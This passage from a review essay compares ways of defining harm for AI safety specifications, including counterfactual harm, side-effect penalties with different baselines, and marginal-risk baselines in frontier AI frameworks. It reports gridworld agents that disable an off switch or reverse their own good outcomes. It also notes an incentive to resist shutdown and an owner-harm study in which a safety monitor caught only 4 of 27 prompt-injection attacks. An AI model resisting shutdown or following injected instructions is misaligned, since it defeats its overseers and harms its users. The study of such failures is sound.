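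The default can also change which action does least harm. Suppose a drug keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery has a 90% chance of a full cure and a 10% chance of death. With a default of d = 1, the expected harm is 0.45 for the drug and 0.05 for surgery. The paper gives 0.5 and 0.1 because it leaves out the comparison with the alternative, but the ranking is the same. If the patient is used to life on the drug and d is 0.5, the expected harm is zero for the drug and still 0.05 for surgery.

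For the two treatments described by Richens and colleagues, Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default. Treatment 2 kills twenty patients in a hundred before the disease can, so it causes all twenty deaths. Treatment 1 also leaves twenty dead, but only sixteen of them would have lived on Treatment 2, and nothing would have saved the other four. The same assumptions give a figure for no treatment:

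| Per hundred patients | Dead | Harmed, by default level | Harmed, by default action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 46 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

An agent that minimises harm measured against the default level picks Treatment 1. If only Treatment 2 is available, it picks that, since leaving patients untreated would then harm forty in a hundred. It therefore avoids the extra deaths that result when a strongly harm-averse agent measures harm against a default action of no treatment.

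The figure of sixteen is no easier to verify than the counterfactual harm of Treatment 2. It relies on the assumption that responses to the two treatments are independent. Without that assumption, the survival rates are consistent with any figure from zero to twenty.

Richens and colleagues also object to calling these sixteen patients harmed. Doctors normally compare a drug with a placebo, and they call the drug less effective, not harmful, if another drug would have worked better for some patients.

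*Quantifying Harm* also allows a weighting function that shrinks or inflates small probabilities, as people tend to do. In its example, a driverless car has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident per trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80% of the limit. If the weighting treats both chances as zero, the faster car counts as less harmful. This is a poor rule for a safety specification, though it may describe how people choose cars. Over a billion trips, the faster cars would have about 1,000 fatal accidents and the slower ones about 500.

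### An absolute test inside a comparative definition

If d is a number fixed in advance, H1 refers to no alternative course of events. It is an outcome prohibition that forbids every outcome with a utility below d. Richens and colleagues also notice this, and compare the default level to a line below which outcomes are intrinsically bad. H2 then tests whether this particular action is responsible for the bad outcome. The definition becomes fully comparative only if the writer sets d to the utility a default action would have given, which the definition allows.

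Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition "an appealing starting point" for a specification that puts a bound on harm. To check all of it, a verifier needs a structural causal model. To check H1 alone, it needs only the probabilities of outcomes. And because every harm must satisfy H1,

P(harm) ≤ P(u(O) < d).

A system that keeps the probability of falling below d under 0.001 therefore also keeps the probability of harm under 0.001, regardless of any unobservable facts about causation. This makes H1 alone a conservative predicate.

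Dropping H2 causes a problem because some people are below the default whatever anyone does. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a disease for which surgery offers only temporary relief. The default is to be alive and healthy, so H1 counts a successful operation as harm by the surgeon, even though no better outcome was possible. A tight cap on H1 would reject every action in such a case. Like a cap on deaths, H1 alone can't distinguish the two treatments.

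If some available action always reaches the default d, any outcome below d is worse than that action would have given. H2 and H3 then follow from H1, so nothing is lost by checking H1 alone. For example, if the only forbidden outcome is an outbreak from a DNA synthesizer's own sequences, printing nothing always reaches the default.

Keeping H2 doesn't fix another weakness of a fixed level. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a thief steals half of someone's lottery winnings. The victim is still rich, so H1 isn't met and the definition doesn't count the theft as a harm. Setting d to what the victim had before the theft would solve this, but the baseline would then be an earlier state of the world instead of a fixed level.

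### The doctor who follows the guidelines

The two groups have criticised each other's definitions at length. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a standard, reliable drug to a patient who turns out to have a rare allergy and suffers a reaction far worse than the original illness. The obvious default action is to follow the guidelines, as the doctor did, so the counterfactual harm is zero. Measured against a default level of wellbeing, the doctor harmed the patient, who ended up below that level and would have been better off without the drug.

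Richens and colleagues answer that the default action for judging whether the drug was harmful should be no treatment, which makes the harm greater than zero. They deny that a default action has to be harmless or morally preferable. Every action does zero harm compared with itself, just as every drug has zero effect compared with itself. In their view, we can't say whether an action was harmful without specifying what it is compared with.

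Beckers and colleagues reply that a default action is of little use if any action can serve as one. Their objection is stronger for a specification than for a judgment of harm made after the event. Richens and colleagues use the guideline treatment as the default when a doctor neglects a patient, and no treatment when a guideline drug causes an allergic reaction. A specification covering both doctors would need both defaults and a rule for choosing between them. With a single default level of wellbeing, "alive and well", both patients count as harmed.

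But under the same default level, a passer-by with no duty of care also causes harm by failing to give the treatment. Richens and colleagues would say that the passer-by merely failed to help.

### Harm in harmless acts

Richens and colleagues argue that causing a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient. In their main example, a soldier is drowning while an officer stands on the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper shoots the soldier.

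The officer could not have saved the soldier. But AC2 lets us hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not fire. If the officer then attempts a rescue, the second sniper doesn't fire either, and the soldier lives. The officer therefore counts as having harmed the soldier by staying on the bank. H3 doesn't rule this out, because the soldier would in fact have died either way and the two outcomes are equally bad. By the same test, attempting a rescue would not have counted as harm, because the soldier drowns without one. A specification that forbade harm would thus require the officer to attempt a rescue that was certain to fail.

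Richens and colleagues compare the definition to measuring harm along every possible set of causal paths and taking the largest result. Their own formula lets its user choose the paths, and Beckers and colleagues object that this allows the user to tailor the verdict. Beckers and colleagues accept that theories of actual causation have not solved cases like the soldier's, where a choice only switches between two routes to the same death. They set the problem aside because it isn't specific to harm, but it would still affect any specification that used their definition.

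In the second example, a variation on the golf-club case, Eve plans to rob Robin but wouldn't dare if he were holding a club. Batman doesn't know this and keeps the clubs, so Eve robs Robin. If d is the utility of having no clubs and not being robbed, the definition implies that Batman has harmed Robin. Richens and colleagues consider this absurd because Batman had no obligation to give the clubs away.

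Beckers and colleagues accept the verdict because they treat harm as morally neutral: a forest fire can do harm, and so can a person who is not to blame. They give the same reply about a thief who steals money that someone else then repays. The theft was wrong, but it did no harm because the victim ends up at the default level.

This is a coherent use of the word, but a specification uses "harm" to define what a system must not do. If harm includes failing to prevent a robbery, a system that must do no harm has to prevent robberies.

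*Quantifying Harm* comes close to this problem in its example of a hospital that could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five dying patients. Beckers and colleagues conclude that leaving Billy alone harms nobody, because the default is for everyone to continue in their current state of health. This conclusion holds only if the five patients' default is to die of their illnesses. If their default is to stay alive, the hospital's refusal to kill Billy is a but-for cause of five deaths, and the definition counts five harms. To avoid this result, the specification's writer has to set each person's default to what would happen if nobody intervened, which brings back a default action.

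### The cost of checking

In their 2022 paper, Beckers and colleagues noted that deciding whether an action did harm is at least as hard as deciding whether it was an actual cause, which is DP-complete. A problem in the class DP combines two questions, one about whether something exists and one about whether something else doesn't. Here, a program must find an alternative and a set of facts to keep fixed, and also show that no smaller part of the action passes the same test. All known methods can require a search that grows exponentially with the number of variables. With thirty yes-or-no variables, there are about a billion sets of facts to consider. An extended version of *Quantifying Harm* proves that deciding whether an action did harm is itself DP-complete, and that computing the amount of harm is also intractable in the worst case.

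Beckers and colleagues doubt that this will matter much in practice. They expect most useful models to have few variables, and large models to have symmetries or simpler summaries. With ten yes-or-no variables, there are only 1,024 sets to check. The but-for test, which they think is often sufficient, doesn't require this search. Richens and colleagues are not convinced, because even their simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions and outcomes.

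Experiments give some support to the optimists. Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020), in *From Checking to Inference*, turned the search into a standard optimisation problem and checked causes within seconds in models with more than 8,000 yes-or-no variables. For models with randomness or more than two values per variable, *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) offers approximate algorithms that are faster but less accurate. An approximate search is less useful to a verifier because it can miss harms, although any harm it does find is real according to the model.

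These programs also start with a known event. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, classify the definition by Beckers and colleagues as one that judges a single past event, unlike measures of how often a treatment harms people in a population. A verifier has to judge actions before anyone takes them, when many facts are still unknown. Twenty unknown yes-or-no facts give about a million possible situations, and a verifier without a shortcut would have to repeat the causal search in each one. A verifier that checks only H1 skips that search, because it needs only the probability that the person's wellbeing will fall below d.

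## Choosing a baseline and testing the behaviour it rewards

Most comparative predicates require the verifier to predict an alternative course of events, which is unnecessary when harm is measured against a fixed level of wellbeing. A poorly chosen alternative can reward strange behaviour. Researchers have found many examples by building baselines into the rewards of simple simulated agents and watching what the agents did.

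This work mostly concerns *side effects*, which are changes an agent makes to its surroundings without its task requiring them. A designer who tells a robot to carry a box across a room doesn't want it to break a vase on the way, but can't list every object it might break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead subtract a general penalty for change. At each step the agent receives

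r − β · d(s_t; s′_t),

where r is the reward for the task, s_t is the actual state at time t, s′_t is the baseline state, d measures how far one has moved from the other, and β sets the size of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent walks round the vase because the detour costs little, but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette. A strict ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette.

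### Five baselines

Let I(s) be the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step, and Iᵏ(s) the state after k such steps.

| Baseline | State used for comparison |
|---|---|
| Starting state | s_0, whatever has happened since |
| Inaction from the start | Iᵗ(s_0) |
| Inaction from the last step | I(s_{t−1}) |
| Future inaction | Iᵏ(s_t), the state k steps ahead if the agent stops acting now |
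| Expert's policy | The state that a known safe policy would have led to, from s_0 or s_{t−1} |

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes a future inaction baseline, Iᵏ(s_t), which is the state reached if the agent does nothing for k steps from s_t. The comparison is with the state k steps ahead if the agent takes its chosen action first and then stops. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses using an expert's policy as the baseline where doing nothing would be dangerous.

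The measure d also matters. A simple choice, *unreachability*, is 1 if the agent can no longer get back to the baseline state, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues prefer *relative reachability*, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state:

d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(0, R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s)),

summed over all states s in the set S. R(x; s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it can't, or somewhere in between if the designer discounts states that take many steps to reach. With two vases, each whole or broken, there are four possible states. Breaking one vase puts two of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75.

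### Sushi, a vase and a box

Krakovna and colleagues tested three of the baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In *Sushi*, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can reach the square in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. In *Vase*, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for removing it. In *Box*, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner. Another world has an off switch that the agent can disable.

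Each agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes. With relative reachability and a slight discount for distant states, the agents did the following:

| World | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Inaction from the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Took the dish off the belt | Left the dish alone | Left the dish alone |
| Vase | Saved the vase | Saved the vase, then put it back on the belt | Saved the vase |
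| Box | Kept the box out of the corner | Kept the box out of the corner | Kept the box out of the corner |
| Off switch | Left it working | Disabled it | Not tested |

When the baseline was the starting state, the agent interfered with the customer because nobody could restore that state after the customer had eaten. An agent with no penalty usually left the dish alone, so the penalty caused the interference.

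With inaction from the start as the baseline, the agent saved the vase and then put it back to break. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so an unbroken vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Suppose that, after saving the vase, the agent would need five steps to reach a state with a broken one. If the discount is 0.99 per step, unreachability is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.049, at every step until the vase breaks. The agent has already collected its 50 points and loses nothing by putting the vase back. Relative reachability without the discount removed the incentive to put the vase back, because a saved vase can still be broken later, so every state remains reachable.

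For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. This makes the failures convincing, since none of the eight values prevented them. The successes are weaker evidence, because a designer who could score an agent on everything that matters would have little need for a general penalty.

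A definition of harm can have the same fault as the penalty in *Vase*, even if it never counts a benefit against the agent. Suppose a hospital's system cures a patient who would otherwise have died, and later gives them a lethal injection. If the baseline is never treating the patient, the patient is no worse off, so the counterfactual harm is zero. The injection does count as harm if the baseline is doing nothing at the last step, because it kills a person who was by then healthy.

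### The open door

Inaction from the last step fixes this problem because the agent is penalised for each change only once, when it makes the change. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the break is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate two futures in which the agent does nothing more, one from the actual state and one from the baseline state, and penalise the difference between them. A discount γ gives later steps less weight. With γ = 0.9, the penalty for a vase that breaks two steps later is 0.9², or 81%, of the penalty for one that breaks at once.

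In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, a simple case defeats this repair. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. Suppose the broken vase carries a penalty of 5 and closing the door costs the agent 1 in lost time:

| | Inaction from the last step | Inaction from the start |
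|---|---|---|
| Leave the door open | 5 | 5 |
| Close the door | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 |

When the baseline is inaction from the last step, the agent receives a penalty for opening the door, because a simulation from that moment shows the vase breaking. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so closing the door does not cancel the penalty. If the penalty covered any change rather than only losses, it would apply even when the agent saved the vase.

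Whether an agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect was part of its task. Saving the vase on the belt was the task, but opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues recommended returning to the baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start, and rewarding the agent for every step on which the task remains done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore side effects, that many tasks have no clear end, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to resist being switched off.

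Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a limited period and compares it with doing nothing for that period. The agent would then have a reason to close the door on its way out, but not to reverse something it did years ago, which other people may have come to rely on. It could still put the vase back on the belt within the period, and the comparison would not count harm that appears after the period ends.

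The 2020 paper also defines interference exactly. An agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy scores higher than the baseline policy when the task reward is set to zero. For example, suppose the designer rewards an agent for keeping future tasks possible, and a dish on a belt will be eaten unless the agent removes it. F₀ is the probability that the next task needs the dish uneaten, and F₁ is the probability that it needs the dish eaten. The agent gains by removing the dish whenever F₀ > (1 − γ)F₁. With γ = 0.99, it removes the dish unless the next task is at least a hundred times as likely to need the dish eaten as uneaten.

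Krakovna and colleagues solve this by ignoring any future task that would have become impossible anyway. In an experiment with small neural networks, this cut interference in the sushi world from 0.64 to 0.05 incidents per episode without changing the number of side effects in the other worlds. They also prove that the method removes the incentive to interfere, provided that nothing happens by chance.

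### Chance and chaos

Suppose that, if the agent stands still, a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent shouldn't stop the person on those occasions or break the vase on the others. If the baseline is only a 0.1 probability of a broken vase, the agent could match it by keeping the person out and breaking the vase itself one time in ten. Krakovna and colleagues would instead compare each outcome with what would have happened on the same occasion, given the same random events, if the agent had stood still. Counterfactual harm relies on the same kind of comparison, and Krakovna and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to make this comparison outside a simulation.

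Comparing single occasions works badly in a chaotic world, where tiny causes have large effects. Naiff and Goel point out that even lifting a finger can alter the weather and, like the drive to the shops, change who is born, so every action leads to a very different world from inaction. According to Lindner and colleagues, a large β would stop the agent from doing anything, while a β small enough to let it act might also let it do serious damage. Better prediction makes the problem worse, because the agent can foresee more of the differences.

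One remedy is to compare only predictable features of the world. In a proposal that Naiff and Goel review, designers would choose billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and require the agent to keep its forecasts of them close to the baseline. Lifting a finger changes which storms occur but hardly changes anyone's forecast. The choice of features still matters a great deal. Killing everyone would count as a trivial change compared with slightly shifting the Earth's orbit if the measure were the mass displaced over a billion years.

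Forecasts are also averages, so an agent that breaks the vase one time in ten would again go unnoticed. To detect this agent, the designer has to compare single occasions, which conflicts with the need to average over occasions to ignore the weather.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of a car on a winding road that will crash if the driver stops steering. If the baseline is inaction from the last step, spilling coffee over the passengers doesn't count as a side effect, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues add that inaction from the start is no safer as a baseline if the system takes over from a human driver when the car is already moving.

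Krakovna and colleagues (2020) say that a baseline should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent doesn't cause those outcomes. Others hold that it should be a safe policy. A default baseline is reasonable for a robot that is only a bystander, but much less reasonable for a system that has taken control of a car, since nobody else is steering.

An expert could replace the "do nothing" baseline with "follow the road at a safe speed", and spilled coffee would then count as harm. But the expert would have to write such a policy for each task, which takes time and isn't always possible. Lindner and colleagues call the design of safe baselines for continuous control an open problem. An expert's policy also contains much of what the specification was supposed to define, because it already describes how a safe driver behaves.

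A penalty on side effects can also discourage an agent from helping. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, built a gridworld in which a person is trapped in a water vat and the agent can free them by smashing it. In one layout, the vat stood on the agent's shortest route to its goal. An agent with no penalty smashed the vat to get past, incidentally rescuing the person in 98.7% of episodes. With a penalty on side effects, the rate fell to 0.3%. Adding a separate reward based on the person's situation raised it to 99.8%, so in this setting the agent needed one incentive to avoid damage and another to help.

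### What an absolute predicate avoids

Suppose a designer gives up on a general penalty and simply forbids certain outcomes or actions. Some of the problems disappear:

| Problem | Outcome prohibition: "no vase breaks" | Action rule: "never touch the customer's dish or drop a vase" |
|---|---|---|
| Interfering with other people | Remains if breakages by other people count | Avoided |
| Putting the saved vase back on the belt | Avoided, because the vase would break | Remains unless the rule also covers belts |
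| Leaving the door open | Avoided | Remains unless the rule also covers doors |
| Excusing harm because inaction is worse | Avoided | Avoided |
| Chaotic effects | Mostly avoided, because only broken vases count | Avoided |

Prohibiting an outcome can make an agent interfere more. If "no vase breaks" covers every vase in the house, the agent has a reason to lock the children out of the living room. The designer can limit the prohibition to vases that the agent breaks, but then has to define what counts as the agent breaking one. If spilled coffee is on the list of prohibited harms, neither version allows a car to spill it even when the car would otherwise crash, but the car still needs a safe way to stop.

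However, designers then have to list the harms in advance. A robot with a rule against breaking vases may still knock over a lamp, and the general penalty was meant to spare designers from having to anticipate every such case.

### Harm to an agent's owner

A recent definition uses the starting state as its baseline but adds a test of causation. Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, consider AI agents that damage the organisation that deploys them, for instance by leaking its passwords or deleting its files. An agent's actions harm the owner if the following two conditions hold:

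- U(s_end) < U(s_0), so the owner is worse off at the end than at the start.
- At least one of the actions is a direct or indirect cause of the change from s_0 to s_end.

Under the second condition, an agent does no harm if it had nothing to do with a loss, so it has no general incentive to prevent every change in its surroundings. But the condition only requires that the agent helped cause the overall change, not that it caused the loss. Suppose a falling market would have cost the owner $100,000, but the agent sells early and the owner loses only $40,000. The owner is worse off than at the start, and the sale helped cause the final state, so the definition counts the sale as harm even though it saved the owner $60,000. Now suppose the agent earns the owner $100,000 and then leaks a password, which costs the owner $60,000. The owner ends up $40,000 better off, so there is no harm under the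 definition. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step would give the right answer in both cases.

Zhang and Jiang tested a safety system that screens an agent's actions with fixed rules and a language model, without calculating the owner's utility. It caught all 176 harmful scenarios in a benchmark of ordinary crimes, but only 4 of 27 attacks in which hidden instructions turned an agent against its user. In some of those attacks, the agent sends money to a plausible recipient, and only someone who knows what the user asked for can tell that the payment is wrong. These results measure how well the system detects harm, so they don't show whether the definition classifies actions sensibly.

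### Marginal risk

AI developers face the same choice of baseline when they decide whether to release a model. Older industries often use absolute limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation rules, under which failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The paper's example of a limit for AI is comparative: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points.

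Developers increasingly assess *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) argues that this approach is sensible in general, because catastrophes are rare and their total probability is very hard to estimate. In 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a framework for assessing the marginal risk of openly released models relative to closed models and non-AI sources.

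The comparison is most natural when an AI system replaces something. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares a new system with the process it would replace, because an organisation often lacks reliable records of how well either one performs. European transport regulators have a similar principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. If each new railway signal replaces an old one and is no more dangerous, the total risk can't rise. But a new AI model usually adds to the models already in use, so the total risk can rise even if the new model is no more dangerous than the others.

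For misuse, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical rates and case studies, and then with them. According to the paper, scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline. Nobody can lose control of a system that doesn't exist, so comparative and absolute limits are the same, as they are for the DNA synthesizer.

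### Competitors as the baseline

Williams and colleagues list four baselines for marginal risk: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. As of October 2025, they found, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models, explicitly or by implication:

| Developer | Comparison in its 2025 framework |
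|---|---|
| Anthropic | May lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because the risk it adds "would be small" |
| OpenAI | May do the same if overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully, but must say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security if public models with similar abilities have weaker security |
| Meta | Sets its critical threshold at catastrophes that would not occur without "this particular model" |
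| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to existing tools, including openly available models |
| Amazon | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |

These frameworks change often. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that Anthropic has released a third version of its policy, which removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, and has published its reasons at length.

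Meta's wording is a but-for test, so it has the usual problem with preemption. If two models can each guide a terrorist through building a weapon, neither meets the threshold. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. No single mine was necessary to cause the cancer, yet some courts would hold all five liable.

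A company that lowers its safeguards to a rival's level leaves the total risk unchanged only under certain conditions. For misuse, criminals would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Accidents are different, because a model that gives dangerous medical advice harms more people if more people use it. The risks of models escaping control also add up. The company also has to judge how well its rival's safeguards work, often from little public information. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

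The best argument for the practice is that a careful company can't remove the risk its rivals have already created. If its own safeguards make no difference, it spends money on them without protecting anyone. This argument may justify one company's decision, but it sets no limit on what all the companies do together.

### Five releases in a row

Suppose the yearly risk of a certain kind of attack is 1% without modern AI, and each of five new models raises it by one percentage point. Suppose also that a rule allows any release that adds no more than one point.

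| Release | Total risk | Added to the latest baseline | Added to the pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 2 | 3% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 3 | 4% | 1 point | 3 points |
| 4 | 5% | 1 point | 4 points |
| 5 | 6% | 1 point | 5 points |

If the baseline includes every model already available, all five releases pass and the risk grows sixfold, from 1% to 6%. With a fixed pre-AI baseline, only the first passes. An absolute cap of 4% would allow the first three. The result also depends on whether each release adds one percentage point or raises the risk by 1% of its current level. In the second case, five releases would bring the risk to only about 1.05%, and it would take about seventy to double it.

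*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this drift, in which each model looks safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. The drift is also easy to miss. If evaluators can measure risk only to within two points, none of the five comparisons with the previous model would show an increase, but a comparison with the pre-AI baseline would.

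The moving baseline works like inaction from the last step, but applies to an industry instead of an agent, and it has the same flaw as in the open door example. Once a developer has released a risky model, the risk is part of the baseline, so the developer gets no credit for reducing it later. A baseline of 2023 technology is a starting state, so evaluators using it would also attribute to AI increases in risk that have other causes, such as cheaper laboratory equipment. To avoid this, they would have to estimate what the risk would be today if nobody had built modern AI, which becomes harder every year.

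Developers can also weaken a comparison by making its baseline vaguer. In early 2025, Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. Stelling and colleagues found that the next version, in September 2025, referred only to "historical rates". Readers can no longer tell which years count, or whether the baseline includes progress already sped up by AI.

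*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists the build-up of risk across the industry as an unsolved problem and classes it as a failure to put agreed methods into practice. That seems to understate the problem, because developers still disagree about what to compare their models with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. The second recommendation requires someone to decide how much total risk is acceptable, and Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks they assessed below 25% on defining that.
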